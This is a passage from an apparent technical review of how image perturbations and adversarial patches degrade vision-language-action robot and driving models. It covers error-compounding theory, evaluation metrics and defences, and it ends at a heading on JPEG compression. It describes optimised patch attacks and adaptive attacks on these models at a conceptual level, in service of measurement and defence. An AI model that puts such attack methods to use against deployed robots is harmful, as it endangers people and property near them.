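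If the perturbation then disappears, the deviation falls to 1 mm within 22 steps. Han and colleagues stopped a real robot arm with a printed patch, and the arm also recovered once they removed the patch.

Joint readings can help with errors in the arm's position, but they can't reveal an error in the target's position, which the model has to get from the cameras or from memory.

The model also needs to have learned what to do when it is off course. In another experiment, Chen and colleagues trained a small VLA model without joint readings. On recorded demonstrations, it was about as accurate as the full model, with position errors 0.93 to 1.03 times as large. In closed loop, it completed 18.2 percent of LIBERO-Object rollouts, while the full model completed 99.6 percent.

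They then restarted the simulator from points just before the grasp in the weaker model's failed rollouts. The full model completed the task in 34 of 36 attempts and the weaker one in 2. When they restarted from the moment of the grasp, the figures were 33 and 2. So most of these situations were still recoverable, but the weaker model rarely recovered. In terms of the equation, two models can have nearly the same e on recorded frames but very different values of ρ. Both models received clean images, so the experiment doesn't show how well either would recover under a perturbation.

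Some mistakes are hard to correct through feedback. If the gripper closes in the wrong place, it may knock the mug over or push it out of reach. The equation no longer applies then, because contact turns a small difference in position into a very different outcome. For example, a 9 mm deviation might be harmless while an 11 mm one ends the task.

Even if the mug stays within reach, the model has to try again after missing it. In Kim and colleagues' tests, π0 did this but RDT-1B did not. If the model is most sensitive to the image at the same moments that it is most sensitive to the starting noise, it is most easily disturbed when a mistake is hardest to undo.

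Longer tasks contain more steps at which the robot can fail. Suppose a task needs four successful grasps or releases, each with a 99 percent chance of success. The robot then completes the task 96 percent of the time. If a perturbation lowers each chance to 90 percent, the robot completes it only 66 percent of the time. This assumes that the steps are independent and that the robot gets no second attempts.

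### Exponential growth in theory

Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) proved in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* that an imitator's error can grow exponentially even when the robot is stable. In their setting, the effects of a disturbance die away exponentially, both when the robot follows a fixed series of commands and when the expert controls it. The expert is deterministic, and its actions vary smoothly with the robot's state. The learner trains only on recordings of the expert, without practising or having an exact model of how the robot responds to commands.

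The theorem covers learned policies that are "simple" in a particular sense. Such a policy uses only the current state, its average action varies smoothly with that state, and any randomness it adds is the same in every state. For some tasks that meet all these conditions, any training method that produces a simple policy can end up with an expected error during execution of at least

C · min(1.05^H · ε, 1/(ML²))

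H is the number of steps, and C is a constant. Up to a constant, ε is the error a good learner can achieve on the demonstrated states, and it shrinks with more demonstrations. L and M limit how steeply the policy's output can change and how sharply it can bend. Over 100 steps, 1.05^H is about 131. The second term is a ceiling, so the guaranteed growth eventually stops. This worst-case result doesn't show that ordinary household tasks are among the bad cases.

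The proof uses two robots that behave identically in the demonstrations but respond differently away from the demonstrated path. When the paper's parameter μ is 0.4, a policy that copies the expert multiplies a small error by 1.4 + a at each step on one robot and by −0.9 + a on the other. The term a is the policy's own reaction to the error, which the demonstrations don't show.

An error shrinks only if its multiplier lies between −1 and 1. The two multipliers are always 2.3 apart, so no value of a shrinks the error on both robots. The best compromise, a = −0.25, makes the error grow by 15 percent per step on each robot. A policy that did nothing would be stable on both robots, but it wouldn't imitate the expert.

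Simchowitz and colleagues also trained policies on a simulated system of this kind. As training went on, ordinary imitation got better at predicting the expert's actions on held-out demonstrations, but its closed-loop error increased. Random actions ended up with less error than any of the learned policies.

They also proved that if the robot may be unstable without feedback, the worst-case error grows like 2^H up to a ceiling, whatever kind of policy the learner uses. But they showed that ordinary imitation can avoid exponential growth if the expert's demonstrations cover a wide enough range of states around the usual path. That guarantee requires smooth policies, an expert that keeps the robot stable and a small enough error on the demonstrations.

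These theorems concern mistakes that remain after learning, when the policy still receives the robot's true state. A perturbed image adds mistakes from a different source, but once the robot carries out a wrong command, its motion follows the same rules. The theorem about simple policies also doesn't cover many VLA models, because they execute chunks of actions or generate actions with randomness that depends on the scene. It therefore doesn't predict that π0.5's errors will grow exponentially.

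### Action chunks and practice at recovering

Zhang and colleagues proved that executing actions in chunks can prevent exponential growth in error. The policy can't react to a deviation while a chunk is running, so it can't make the deviation worse by reacting wrongly. On a stable robot, the deviation dies away by itself. If the chunks are long enough, the total squared error stays within a constant multiple of the error on demonstrated states, however long the task is.

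The proof requires the robot to be stable without feedback from the policy. Many arms roughly meet this condition because low-level controllers pull them towards target positions. The policy must also be stable under the robot behaviour implied by its predictions, even if the real robot behaves differently. The benefit comes from executing several actions before the next observation, so predicting a long chunk alone isn't enough.

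In simulation, executing slightly longer chunks of actions greatly improved success on a tool-hanging task. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot that lacks this kind of stability, chunks made performance much worse. The tool-hanging policies received the exact state of the scene instead of camera images, so the result doesn't show how chunks affect performance when the images are wrong.

If a single bad frame shifts each of a chunk's 25 relative movements by 1 mm in the same direction, the gripper ends up 25 mm out of place. If the actions are instead target positions, as they are for π0.5, an error of 1 mm in every target leaves the arm only about 1 mm off. When every frame is perturbed, each new chunk starts from a bad image. The guarantee doesn't cover that case because it assumes correct observations.

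Zhang and colleagues studied a different way to collect demonstrations for robots that aren't stable on their own. They add small random disturbances to the expert's movements but record the action the expert intended, so the data include examples of returning to the path. With half the demonstrations disturbed and half clean, the bound on the squared error grows only in proportion to task length. This bound requires smooth robot motion, smooth policies and an expert that can recover from disturbances.

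The method worked well in simulated control tasks, but imitation failed badly when the data recorded the disturbed actions instead of the intended ones. If the theory carries over to VLA models, training on data from the method should lower ρ. It wouldn't remove e, the error that a perturbed image adds at each step.

### Does the error have to grow?

A strong attack may make a task fail before errors build up over many steps. Dai and colleagues' perturbation displaced FastWAM-Joint's gripper by 13.3 cm after a single action chunk, which is many times the clearance of an ordinary grasp. The buildup of errors matters more for weaker perturbations, whose effect on any one action is too small to make the gripper miss.

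Other parts of the explanation also have direct evidence from robot models. Tai measured the change in single predictions, and many closed-loop tests have measured task failures. Ye and colleagues' results show that the positions the arm drifts into affect the outcome.

The growth rate is an inference from theory. Neither Simchowitz and colleagues nor Zhang and colleagues measured ρ for a VLA model with perturbed images. Small image changes may have their largest effect when the gripper opens or closes, and they may switch a model from one memorised movement to another. These ideas are also inferences, based on experiments that changed the starting noise, injected activations, moved objects or used new backgrounds.

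## Which measurements reveal the risk?

When an image is perturbed, a driving model's average error can stay almost the same even though many of its planned paths change. A robot arm can still complete its task but drop the object along the way. The table compares six measurements that researchers use to judge how a model responds to a perturbed image, none of which directly measures recognition.

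| Measurement | What researchers compare or count | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Action deviation | The actions predicted from the clean and perturbed images | Whether the new action is any worse |
| Average displacement error (ADE) | A planned path and the path a human driver took | Large shifts that leave the average error unchanged |
| Tail frequency | Cases in which the deviation exceeds a set limit | Harmful shifts below the limit, and whether those above it do harm |
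| Closed-loop success | Completed rollouts | How the robot completed the task |
| Safety cost | How far and how long the robot enters dangerous zones | Hazards nobody defined, and robots that do nothing |
| Consistency of explanations | The model's text before and after the change, or its text and its path | Wrong paths with unchanged or matching text |

### A steady average and many moved paths

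For *Lost in Fog* (May 2026), Priyadershi and Frtunikj ran Alpamayo R1 on 1,996 recorded driving scenes, first with clean images and then with each of eight corruptions. ADE is the distance d between the planned path and the human driver's path, averaged over the 64 waypoints:

ADE = (d₁ + d₂ + … + d₆₄) / 64

For action deviation, they used the L2 distance between the clean and perturbed paths. If this covers all 64 waypoints, and g is the gap between the two paths at each one, the deviation is

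D = √(g₁² + g₂² + … + g₆₄²)

On clean images, the ADE was 2.00 m. The table shows how it changed, and how often the path and the explanation changed.

| Corruption | Change in ADE | Paths with D above 5 m | Explanations changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise, standard deviation 10 | +0.01 m | 18.8% | 18.1% |
| Noise, standard deviation 30 | +0.07 m | 48.5% | 35.0% |
| Noise, standard deviation 50 | +0.15 m | 61.0% | 45.4% |
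| Noise, standard deviation 70 | +0.30 m | 70.6% | 52.7% |
| Brightness × 0.4 | +0.05 m | 51.7% | 39.0% |
| Brightness × 1.6 | +0.06 m | 34.7% | 31.9% |
| Light fog | +0.06 m | 18.1% | 16.9% |
| Heavy fog | +0.09 m | 47.3% | 33.8% |

The mildest noise raised ADE by 1 cm, which could easily be chance (p = 0.64), yet nearly a fifth of the paths moved by more than 5 m. Darkening the images moved over half of the paths that far, but the rise in ADE wasn't statistically significant. ADE can stay the same because some paths move closer to the driver's while others move away. A single path can also move a lot while its error stays the same. If the clean plan puts the car 2 m behind the driver's position and the perturbed plan puts it 2 m ahead, the error is 2 m both times.

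The 5 m limit is less strict than it sounds, because D seems to be a total over the 64 steps. *When and How Severely* (Priyadershi and Frtunikj, 2026) describes D as aggregated over those steps. D can't be the average gap between the clean and perturbed paths, because its mean over all eight corruptions was about 10 m, while each path was only about 2 m from the driver's. The paper says a 5 m deviation is enough to cross several lanes, which would be true of a 5 m sideways shift at one point but not necessarily of a 5 m total.

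If the gap is the same at every waypoint, a total of 5 m is 5/√64, or about 0.63 m, at each waypoint. If the gap grows steadily from zero, it reaches 1.07 m after 6.4 seconds. A car driving 0.6 km/h faster than planned would produce that gap. A sideways gap of the same size would be more serious, since a car 1.9 m wide has 0.8 m of room on each side in a 3.5 m lane.

The total also depends mostly on the later part of the path. If the gap grows steadily, 87 percent of the sum of squares comes from the last 3.2 seconds, and a car in closed loop would normally replan before reaching them. In the simulator used for *A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), the car executes only the first predicted waypoint before it replans. After a model was trained in that simulator, its full paths were collision-free in 53.4 percent of cases, compared with 76.5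 percent for a version trained on recorded scenes. The paper suggests that closed-loop training improves the first waypoint but makes the rest worse.

A low deviation doesn't prove that a model drives well. A planner that ignored its cameras and kept the car's current speed would have a deviation of zero under every corruption. In *Lost in Fog*, such a planner had an average displacement error (ADE) of 6.32 m. *LaWanle* (2026) notes that models can get low displacement errors on nuScenes, a common driving dataset, by simply continuing the car's own motion.

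### Harmful shifts or other acceptable paths?

Braking a little earlier or later is often fine, so a changed path isn't necessarily worse. Alpamayo R1 also chooses each word of its explanation partly at random, and a temperature setting controls how random the choice is. At a temperature of 0, the model always chooses the most likely word. Priyadershi and Frtunikj used a temperature of 0.6 and the same random numbers for the clean and perturbed runs.

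The same random numbers don't guarantee the same choice, though. Suppose the model gives "slow" a probability of 52 percent and writes it whenever the random number is below 0.52. A random number of 0.51 produces "slow". If faint noise lowers the probability to 50 percent, the same random number produces a different word. The rest of the explanation and the path may then change too, although both plans could be acceptable.

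The study lacks a control run that repeats the clean images with a different seed. If a new seed alone moved about 20 percent of the paths by more than 5 m, the 18.8 percent under mild noise would be unremarkable. If it moved only 2 percent that far, the noise would be responsible for most of the shifts.

ADE barely changed under mild noise, meaning the new paths were on average about as close to the human driver's as the old ones. Many of the shifts were therefore probably between similarly good plans. When the noise had a standard deviation of 70, ADE rose by 0.30 m, far more than chance would explain, so at least some of those paths got worse. Priyadershi and Frtunikj argue that the growing share of large deviations doesn't look like sensible caution. But stronger noise also alters word probabilities more, so it would change more choices even between acceptable plans.

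ADE differences of a few centimetres in the table are too small to rank corruptions reliably. A second set of results came from an experiment that turned explanations on and off. With explanations on, the ADE was 2.01 m for clean images and 1.97 m for noise with a standard deviation of 30, whereas the first set gave 2.07 m for the same noise.

*GWMDriveVLA* (Fu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) measured how much random sampling matters on clean images. Planned paths were scored from 0 to 100, and a score could drop to zero if the path led to a collision or off the road. For three models, changing the random seed moved the average score by 0.12 to 0.18 points, while picking the best of six paths in each scene raised it by 0.90 to 1.34 points. The average can therefore stay steady even when sampling makes a difference in individual scenes.

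A small shift in the path occasionally makes a large difference to the score. In 1.18 percent of scenes, one model's best and worst of the six paths stayed within 1 m of each other but scored at least 50 points apart. This supports Li and Yang's objection to judging harm by the size of a change in the plan, since researchers also need to check what the car would hit.

As with robot arms, a model's score on clean images is a poor guide to its score on corrupted ones. In tests by Fu and colleagues, AutoVLA scored slightly higher than OneVL on clean images, 89.5 against 88.9. Halving the brightness lowered AutoVLA's score to 80.4 but OneVL's only to 88.2. Simulated snow reversed the order of 17 of 55 pairs of models.

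### What a changed explanation can reveal

In *Lost in Fog*, the explanation changed in 5,443 of the 15,968 perturbed runs. The mean deviation was 21.8 m in those runs and 4.1 m in the rest, which is the 5.3-fold difference mentioned earlier. Among the runs with a changed explanation, the amount of rewording, measured by word overlap, had almost no correlation with deviation (−0.03).

This link doesn't prove that the new explanation changed the path. A misread image or a different random choice could change both. Artificially changing the explanation does affect Alpamayo's path, but *VLADriveBench* found a weaker effect in R1 than in the later version 1.5. It treats its effect sizes as upper limits because its simulated images differ from the real images the models were trained on.

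When a model's explanation changes, its decision often stays the same. Nearly all the changed explanations in *Lost in Fog* named a different action or object, but in the follow-up analysis, 71 percent kept the same general type of action.

A large shift can occur without a change in the explanation, even when nobody is trying to preserve the text. Under the mildest noise, the explanation changed in 79 percent of the cases with a deviation above 5 m. Under the strongest noise, it changed in 63 percent of the cases above 5 m and 27 percent of the cases below. This comparison requires a clean version of the same image, so it can be used in the laboratory but not directly as an alarm in a moving car.

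Checking whether an explanation matches the path from the same run doesn't require a clean image. *Drive the Thoughts* did this by hand for 150 outputs of Alpamayo 1.5. A third of the explanations were unreliable, mostly because they described something the images didn't support. Of the 100 reliable explanations, 26 didn't match the path. Seven of those 26 paths were unsafe, compared with 2 of the 74 that matched. The researchers chose the outputs to cover varied situations and didn't perturb the images, so these rates don't describe ordinary driving or the effect of perturbations.

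### Noise limits for different driving situations

An average over all scenes can also hide differences between situations. In *When and How Severely* (June 2026), Priyadershi and Frtunikj sorted the runs from *Lost in Fog* by what the car was doing. For each situation, they looked for the strongest tested noise at which ADE stayed within 15 percent of its clean value. They also calculated how often a run with a changed explanation had a very large deviation.

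| Situation | Clean ADE | Allowed increase (15%) | Noise limit | Very large deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lane keeping | 1.31 m | 0.20 m | 50 | 2.9% |
| Following a vehicle | 1.75 m | 0.26 m | 50 | 3.0% |
| Passing | 1.54 m | 0.23 m | 70 | 3.3% |
| Right turn | 3.11 m | 0.47 m | 70 | 6.8% |
| Intersection | 2.12 m | 0.32 m | 70 | 8.8% |
| Stop signal | 2.47 m | 0.37 m | 70 | 11.8% |

The model seems to tolerate more noise at stop signals than in lane keeping, but its errors at stop signals are four times as likely to be very large. Priyadershi and Frtunikj conclude that a safety specification needs both a noise limit and a measure of error severity for each situation. This is sensible because a model that rarely fails can still make large errors.

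The noise limits are weaker evidence. Each allowance is a percentage of the clean error, so situations with a larger clean error are allowed a larger increase. In *Lost in Fog*, corruption raised ADE by up to 0.36 m at stop signals and 0.34 m when following a vehicle. The first increase is just within its allowance and the second is not, although they are nearly equal in metres.

The overall limit of 50 also depends on a difference of 5 mm. For the scenes with a labelled situation, the ADE at a noise level of 70 was 2.214 m, just above the allowed 2.209 m. When Priyadershi and Frtunikj resampled the scenes, stop signals reached the limit of 70 in only 56 percent of resamples.

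To measure severity, they fitted a mixture of bell curves to the deviations in runs with changed explanations. The best fit had six curves, which they treat as six severity bands, with means from 5.3 to 124.2 m. The "very large" deviations in the table are in the top two bands, with means of 76 and 124 m. The bands are convenient for describing the tail, but they don't show that the model has six distinct ways of failing, because a smooth distribution with a long tail can also need several bell curves for a good fit.

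The bands don't measure harm, because the recorded scenes provide no collisions or broken traffic rules to compare them with. Driving through a red light and waiting needlessly at a green one could produce the same deviation.

### Recorded actions and real rollouts

Robot-arm researchers often measure action error, the difference between a model's actions and those in a recorded demonstration. It resembles ADE and has similar weaknesses. *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?* (Cowling, 2026) compared this error with the results of 930 rollouts in which a real arm had to put a green ball in a basket.

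After training on 200 demonstrations, SmolVLA and a version of π0.5 had almost the same action error (4.98 and 5.11), but SmolVLA succeeded in 38 percent of rollouts and π0.5 in 73 percent. Nearly all the difference came from rollouts in which SmolVLA's arm never left its resting position. When the arm did start, SmolVLA succeeded 71 percent of the time and π0.5 73 percent. Demonstrations always contain movement, so an error score based on them can't reveal this failure.

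Lighting affected the same kind of failure in Diffusion Policy, a smaller robot model without a language backbone. Its arm started in 2 of 50 rollouts in ordinary room light, which was dimmer than the training light, and in 16 of 50 in brighter light. SmolVLA's arm started in 32 of 50 rollouts in room light and 36 of 50 in brighter light, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Cowling also points out that models that sample their actions can lose points for choosing a different valid motion. The same problem makes the shifts in *Lost in Fog* hard to interpret.

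Error tracks task success more closely when it is measured at the right moments. *Critical Interval MSE* (Huang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) counted errors only while the robot was grasping, inserting or carefully positioning something, and allowed for small timing differences. Across 27 versions of robot models in simulation, the rank correlation between error and success strengthened from −0.61 to −0.87, where −1 would mean that lower error always went with higher success. The correlation was weaker with new backgrounds and table textures, partly because many versions almost never succeeded there.

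These studies compare different models, so they don't directly show how well action deviation predicts the outcome when a single model receives a perturbed image. They are consistent with the TRACO result that a low average can hide a decisive mistake. Suppose a perturbation shifts the gripper's target by 1 mm in 190 steps and by 20 mm in the 10 steps around the grasp. The average shift is under 2 mm, but a gripper with 1 cm of clearance would miss the object.

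### Successful rollouts that look different

Measuring closed-loop success avoids having to compare valid motions, but it gives a clean grasp and a lucky recovery the same score. *Is Success All You Need?* (Higham, Izzo and colleagues, 2026) uses *LIBERO-Plus* to study how perturbations change the rollouts that still succeed. In one example, π0.5 dropped a bowl after the camera angle changed, picked it up again and finished the task, which the simulator counted as a success.

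The study measured how long each rollout took, how much the gripper opened and closed, and the arm's jerk, which is how abruptly its acceleration changes. The table shows the results for two models on LIBERO-Spatial after the camera position changed. VLANeXt is a VLA model that also uses flow matching.

| Measurement | π0.5 | VLANeXt |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 69.7% | 68.0% |
| Change in duration | +22.5% | +4.2% |
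| Change in mean jerk | +24.1% | +3.2% |
| Change in gripper movement | +37.8% | +2.5% |

π0.5's success rate stayed nearly the same when its input images changed, but its successful rollouts became much slower and jerkier. The results for blur, fog and glass distortion are more relevant to small image changes than those for a moved camera. On LIBERO-Object, these corruptions lowered π0.5's success rate only slightly, from 99.4 to 95.6 percent, but raised the mean jerk of its successful rollouts by 12.8 percent. With new backgrounds on LIBERO-Long, its success rate was slightly higher than on the original tasks (96.9 against 94.6 percent), but jerk rose by 8.2 percent.

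Across 63 combinations of model, task suite and perturbation, larger losses of success tended to come with more gripper movement (a rank correlation of 0.56) and more jerk (0.43). The distance the gripper travelled was almost uncorrelated with these losses, so measuring path length alone would have missed most of the change.

Measuring only successful rollouts can also make a perturbation seem harmless. If the perturbation turns every clumsy recovery into a failure, only the smooth rollouts remain in the comparison. Higham and colleagues suggest this as one reason some perturbations made successful rollouts more alike. Researchers could avoid this by also measuring movement in failed rollouts, at least up to the point of failure.

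### Counting danger before an accident

Rough movement isn't always dangerous, so some benchmarks measure hazards directly. Lyu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *ForesightSafety-VLA*, placed hazards such as hot pans, table edges and fragile objects in 66 simulated tasks. They calculate a safety margin at every moment. For a hot object, it is

q = distance to the object − minimum safe distance

A negative q is a violation. A small positive q puts the robot in a warning zone, where the safety cost rises as q falls. Suppose the minimum allowed distance is 5 cm and the warning zone extends another 5 cm. An arm that normally passes 11 cm from a pan has no safety cost. If an image change moves it 3 cm closer, it enters the warning zone and the cost rises, even though the arm touches nothing and completes the task.

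Lyu and colleagues tested visual changes by first altering the lighting, then also altering appearance, viewpoint and visibility, and finally adding an adversarial patch. On ten of the tasks, safety cost rose while the rate of safe success was declining but had not fully collapsed. A robot can therefore become more dangerous while it still completes some of its tasks. Lyu and colleagues didn't measure whether the models still recognised the hazards.

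The total safety cost doesn't distinguish a brief close call from long exposure, so the time spent in warning zones or in violation is also counted. In one successful rollout, the robot lifted a pot but spent 62 percent of the time in one of these states. By contrast, a robot that froze far from any hazard could have no safety cost.

Safety scores on perturbed images need a baseline from clean images, because models often break safety rules on those too. *SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) checked existing simulated tasks for hard contact, disturbed objects and similar problems. Fifteen models with success rates above 90 percent on LIBERO broke at least one safety rule in 18 to 28 percent of rollouts.

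Counting rule violations can't show whether a perturbation makes things worse if nearly every clean rollout already breaks the rule. *SPECOLA* (2026) checked a task in which the robot turns on a stove, using a contact-force limit of 140 newtons. π0.5 succeeded in all 50 rollouts but exceeded the limit in 47, each time while pressing the stove's button. In such cases, measuring how far the force exceeds the limit, and for how long, can still reveal a perturbation's effect.

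### Testing perception, action and outcome together

A test of the report's central question would score the same perturbed images for perception, action deviation and closed-loop outcome. Researchers would start the simulator from the same state each time and run the robot under four conditions:

- clean images
- clean images with a different random seed
- images with random noise of the same size as the perturbation
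- images with the perturbation

The second condition shows how much the robot's behaviour varies without any image change. For a perturbation with an L-infinity bound of 4/255, the noise should move each pixel value randomly up or down by the full 4 steps, so that it is at least as large as the perturbation. For a patch, the control would be a random pattern of the same size in the same place.

Once a robot acting on perturbed images has moved, it no longer sees the same scene as a robot acting on clean images. At each step, the simulator should therefore also produce a clean image of the perturbed robot's current scene. Researchers can then give the model both images, with the same random numbers, and measure the action deviation. This measures deviation in the scenes the robot actually reaches, which the TRACO experiments showed to be important.

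The same image pairs can be used to test perception. An object detector would show whether the target is still recognisable, and linear probes could test whether the model's own features still encode the target's position. Both results should include position errors in centimetres, because the usual detection scores can look good even when the error is large enough to make a grasp fail.

Researchers should report results separately for approaching, grasping, carrying and releasing. Besides the average deviation, they should report how often the deviation exceeds the gripper's clearance, a limit they can set before the test. They should also report both task success and safety violations, so that completing a task dangerously doesn't count as harmless.

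Matching the starting states also makes the statistics more sensitive. *Successful but Unsafe* (2026), a study of simulated navigation, ran the same episodes with the same seed under two conditions and compared success with McNemar's test, which uses only the pairs with different outcomes. Suppose that in 200 pairs, 30 rollouts succeed with random noise but fail with the perturbation, and 10 do the opposite. If the two were equally harmful, a split at least this uneven would occur about 0.2 percent of the time.

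The most informative rollouts would succeed with noise but fail with the perturbation, while the perception scores stay normal until the mistake. In these rollouts, the model would take a wrong action without any perception failure that the detector or probes could measure. If the target's position can no longer be recovered by the probes but the detector still finds it, the image still contains the information but the model's own perception has failed.

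The simulator results would still need checking on a real robot. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) cites a comparison of six versions of robot models in which action error had an average correlation of 0.31 with real-world success, whereas success in a visually matched simulator had a correlation of 0.92. On a real robot, researchers can save each camera frame before adding a digital perturbation, so they have clean and perturbed versions of the same moment. They can't do this with a printed patch, so they would have to alternate trials with the optimised patch and the random one. They would also need more than the ten trials per condition common in such tests, because ten trials leave a standard error of about 15 percentage points when the success rate is near one half, and 100 trials reduce it to 5.

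## How much do robust training, input cleaning and detection help?

Defences can restore much of the success that a robot loses to noise, blur or a known patch, often with little drop in performance on clean images. It is less clear whether they would stop an attacker who knows about them. Such an attacker can use an adaptive attack, which includes the defence in the optimisation to find a perturbation that still works. Of the defences below, only JPEG compression was clearly tested against one. The detector described earlier that compares the image with the robot's joint angles was also tested this way.

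### Retraining the vision encoder

Xu, Koh and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models*, developed the EDPA patch attack and a defence against it. The defence retrains OpenVLA's vision encoder E and uses the original encoder E₀ as a reference. For a clean image x and the same image with a patch, x′, it minimises

½‖E(x) − E₀(x)‖² + ½‖E(x′) − E₀(x)‖²

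The E(x) term keeps the features of clean images as they were, so the rest of the model needs no retraining. The E(x′) term pulls the features of the patched image towards the clean ones. Training uses every intermediate patch from the attack's optimisation and starts a new patch every 1,000 steps, so the encoder doesn't just learn to ignore one pattern.

The table shows failure rates in percent, averaged over the four LIBERO suites. UPA is an attack that changes the direction the gripper moves.

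| Patch | Original encoder | Retrained encoder |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25.3 | 26.8 |
| Random noise | 46.7 | 27.2 |
| EDPA | 100 | 65.8 |
| UPA | 97.4 | 61.4 |
| UADA | 97.4 | 78.3 |

A random patch has almost no effect on the retrained encoder, but optimised patches still make the robot fail most of the time. On LIBERO-Long, it fails in 91 percent of rollouts with an EDPA patch. Retraining also raised failures on clean images, only slightly on average but from 12.0 to 17.3 percent on LIBERO-Object.

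Xu and colleagues don't say whether they optimised new test patches against the retrained encoder. If they reused the old patches, an attacker with the retrained weights could probably do more harm than the table shows.

### Two methods called RobustVLA

The RobustVLA method from Guo and colleagues trains π0 to produce the same action when its input is perturbed. It adds a second loss to π0's usual flow-matching loss,

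‖v(A(τ), ω(o)) − u‖²

where ω perturbs the observation o, while the target u, the direction from the noise to the demonstrated action, stays the same. An algorithm chooses the kind of perturbation for each training step. It favours those that raise the loss most, but still tries the others from time to time. The method also adds optimised image perturbations of up to 8/255 and trains the model on worst-case errors in the demonstrated actions.

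π0's average success rate on LIBERO under six image perturbations rose from 62.6 to 90.0 percent, while its success rate on clean images barely changed (96.0 against 95.5 percent). With a tenth of the pixels turned black or white, success rose from 20.8 to 93.8 percent. Under colour jitter, it rose only from 61.7 to 69.5 percent. Training on randomly chosen perturbations gave an average of only 69.9 percent.

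These tests mostly used the same kinds of image perturbation as the training, so they don't measure how well the model performs on unfamiliar ones. The main results also include no attacks with optimised image perturbations, even though the model was trained on them.

RobustVLA also helped on a physical robot arm. In one task, Guo and colleagues disturbed the images, surroundings, motors or spoken instructions. With 25 demonstrations, π0 succeeded in 37.5 percent of trials and RobustVLA in 92.5 percent. With 100 demonstrations, the rates were 65.0 and 95.0 percent. More data therefore helped π0, but less than the new training method did.

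Hongyin Zhang, Shuo Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *RobustVLA: Robustness-Aware Reinforcement Post-Training for Vision-Language-Action Models*, use the same name for a different method. They start from OpenVLA-OFT and train it by reinforcement learning, in which the robot practises in simulation and learns from its successes and failures. To the usual loss they add a penalty on

‖∇ₛ log π(a|s)‖²

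One penalty measures how sharply the probability of the chosen action a changes with the model's input s, so it discourages a large Jacobian. Another limits how much the average action changes from one training update to the next.

Computing the Jacobian penalty on pixels would take too much memory, so the method computes it on features inside the language backbone. The penalty therefore mainly limits J(action) in the earlier product J(action) · J(encoder), and a perturbation could still greatly change the vision encoder's features.

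The penalties raised average success only slightly under five image perturbations, including rotations of up to 30 degrees, from 80.8 percent with reinforcement learning alone to 82.5 percent. With rotated images and noisy actions combined, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded 69.5 percent of the time. Reinforcement learning alone raised this to 78.2 percent, the penalties to 78.7 percent, and a gradual increase in training noise to 82.1 percent. Most of the improvement thus came from reinforcement learning rather than from the Jacobian penalty. The study does not report the trained model's success rate without perturbations, and it does not test optimised perturbations.

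### Filtering features in the projector

Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *StableVLA*, traced corrupted images through a VLA model and found that much of the damage to the features appeared in the projector between the vision encoder and the language backbone. In VLA-Adapter, a model with half a billion parameters, they replaced the projector with one based on the information bottleneck principle, designed to keep the information that the task needs and discard the rest.

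Each image tile has a list of features, and each position in that list is a channel. The new projector measures how strongly pairs of channels vary together across the image. It stores the results in a table G and converts them into weights between 0 and 1:

A = sigmoid(τG)

The projector then mixes the channels according to these weights, with τ learned during training. Fu and colleagues expect noisy channels to vary independently of those that describe objects and therefore to receive weights near zero. But the sigmoid of zero is 0.5, so the formula alone would not remove an unrelated channel, and the projector may work for a different reason. An ordinary projector runs alongside this one to preserve fine spatial detail.

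The table gives success rates (%) averaged over the LIBERO suites, for up to 19 kinds of corruption. StableVLA and VLA-Adapter were trained without these corruptions.

| Corruption strength | VLA-Adapter | StableVLA | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.2 | 96.7 | 96.8 |
| 3 | 76.9 | 89.1 | 87.2 |
| 4 | 58.3 | 80.8 | 78.9 |
| 5 | 40.3 | 67.4 | 62.7 |

StableVLA scores 27 points higher than VLA-Adapter at the highest strength and does no worse on clean images. The benefit nearly disappears on the Calvin benchmark, where StableVLA completes 1.51 tasks out of five on average at that strength, against 1.44 for VLA-Adapter. Fu and colleagues adjusted, for each group of tasks, how often training switched off the ordinary projector, which may account for some of the gain on LIBERO.

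StableVLA, VLA-Adapter and π0.5 were tested on a real two-armed robot with noise or blur added to the images, oil smeared on the lens, or plastic covering it. Averaged over four tasks, StableVLA's success rate fell from 60 to about 44 percent, VLA-Adapter's from 58 to 21 percent, and π0.5's from 83 to 48 percent. StableVLA's rate fell the least, but π0.5 still succeeded slightly more often because it started higher. Each task had only ten trials per condition. The main experiments include no optimised perturbations.

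### Restoring damaged images

Cleaning the input image avoids retraining the VLA model. In *Improving Robustness of Vision-Language-Action Models by Restoring Corrupted Visual Inputs*, Guarnizo Orjuela, Scappatura and colleagues (2026) trained a separate network to do this, using pairs of clean and corrupted images. Its loss combines pixel differences, structural similarity (SSIM) and the output of another network that classifies images as restored or real. The table gives success rates on LIBERO-Long in percent.

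| Image | π0.5 | π0.5, restored | SmolVLA | SmolVLA, restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 90 | 89 | 43 | 33 |
| Black square in the centre | 65 | 89 | 16 | 11 |
| Gaussian noise | 87 | 79 | 13 | 4 |
| Black lines over 20% of the image | 62 | 89 | 1 | 15 |
| Black lines over 50% of the image | 2 | 87 | 0 | 3 |
| Water drops | 68 | 87 | 11 | 15 |

Image restoration works very well for π0.5 when lines cover half the image. It may do harm under Gaussian noise, which π0.5 already tolerates, because the success rate fell from 87 to 79 percent with restoration. That drop could be chance if each result comes from about 100 rollouts, as the use of whole percentages suggests.

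A black square can hide an object completely, so the restoration network has to fill in what is behind it. The recovery in this test was possible because the network trained on images from the same ten tasks. In an unfamiliar kitchen, it might draw an object in the wrong place or one that isn't there. The test is also limited because the network trained on all five kinds of corruption in the table.

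SmolVLA does worse with restored images even when the originals are clean. On Meta-World, another simulated benchmark, restoration lowered its success rate on clean images from 58 to 47 percent, though it helped under every corruption. Guarnizo Orjuela and colleagues suggest that smaller models are more sensitive to subtle changes that restoration introduces, and they propose using restoration only after detecting a corruption. The restoration model's training loss doesn't include the robot's actions, so an image that scores well on fidelity can still lead to a worse movement. They didn't test restoration against an attacker.

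Guo and colleagues also tested BYOVLA, an older cleaning method that finds and paints over background regions the model is sensitive to. It raised π0's average success under their six image perturbations by only 4 points. Each rollout took about 50 times as long as with RobustVLA.

### JPEG compression against DRIFT

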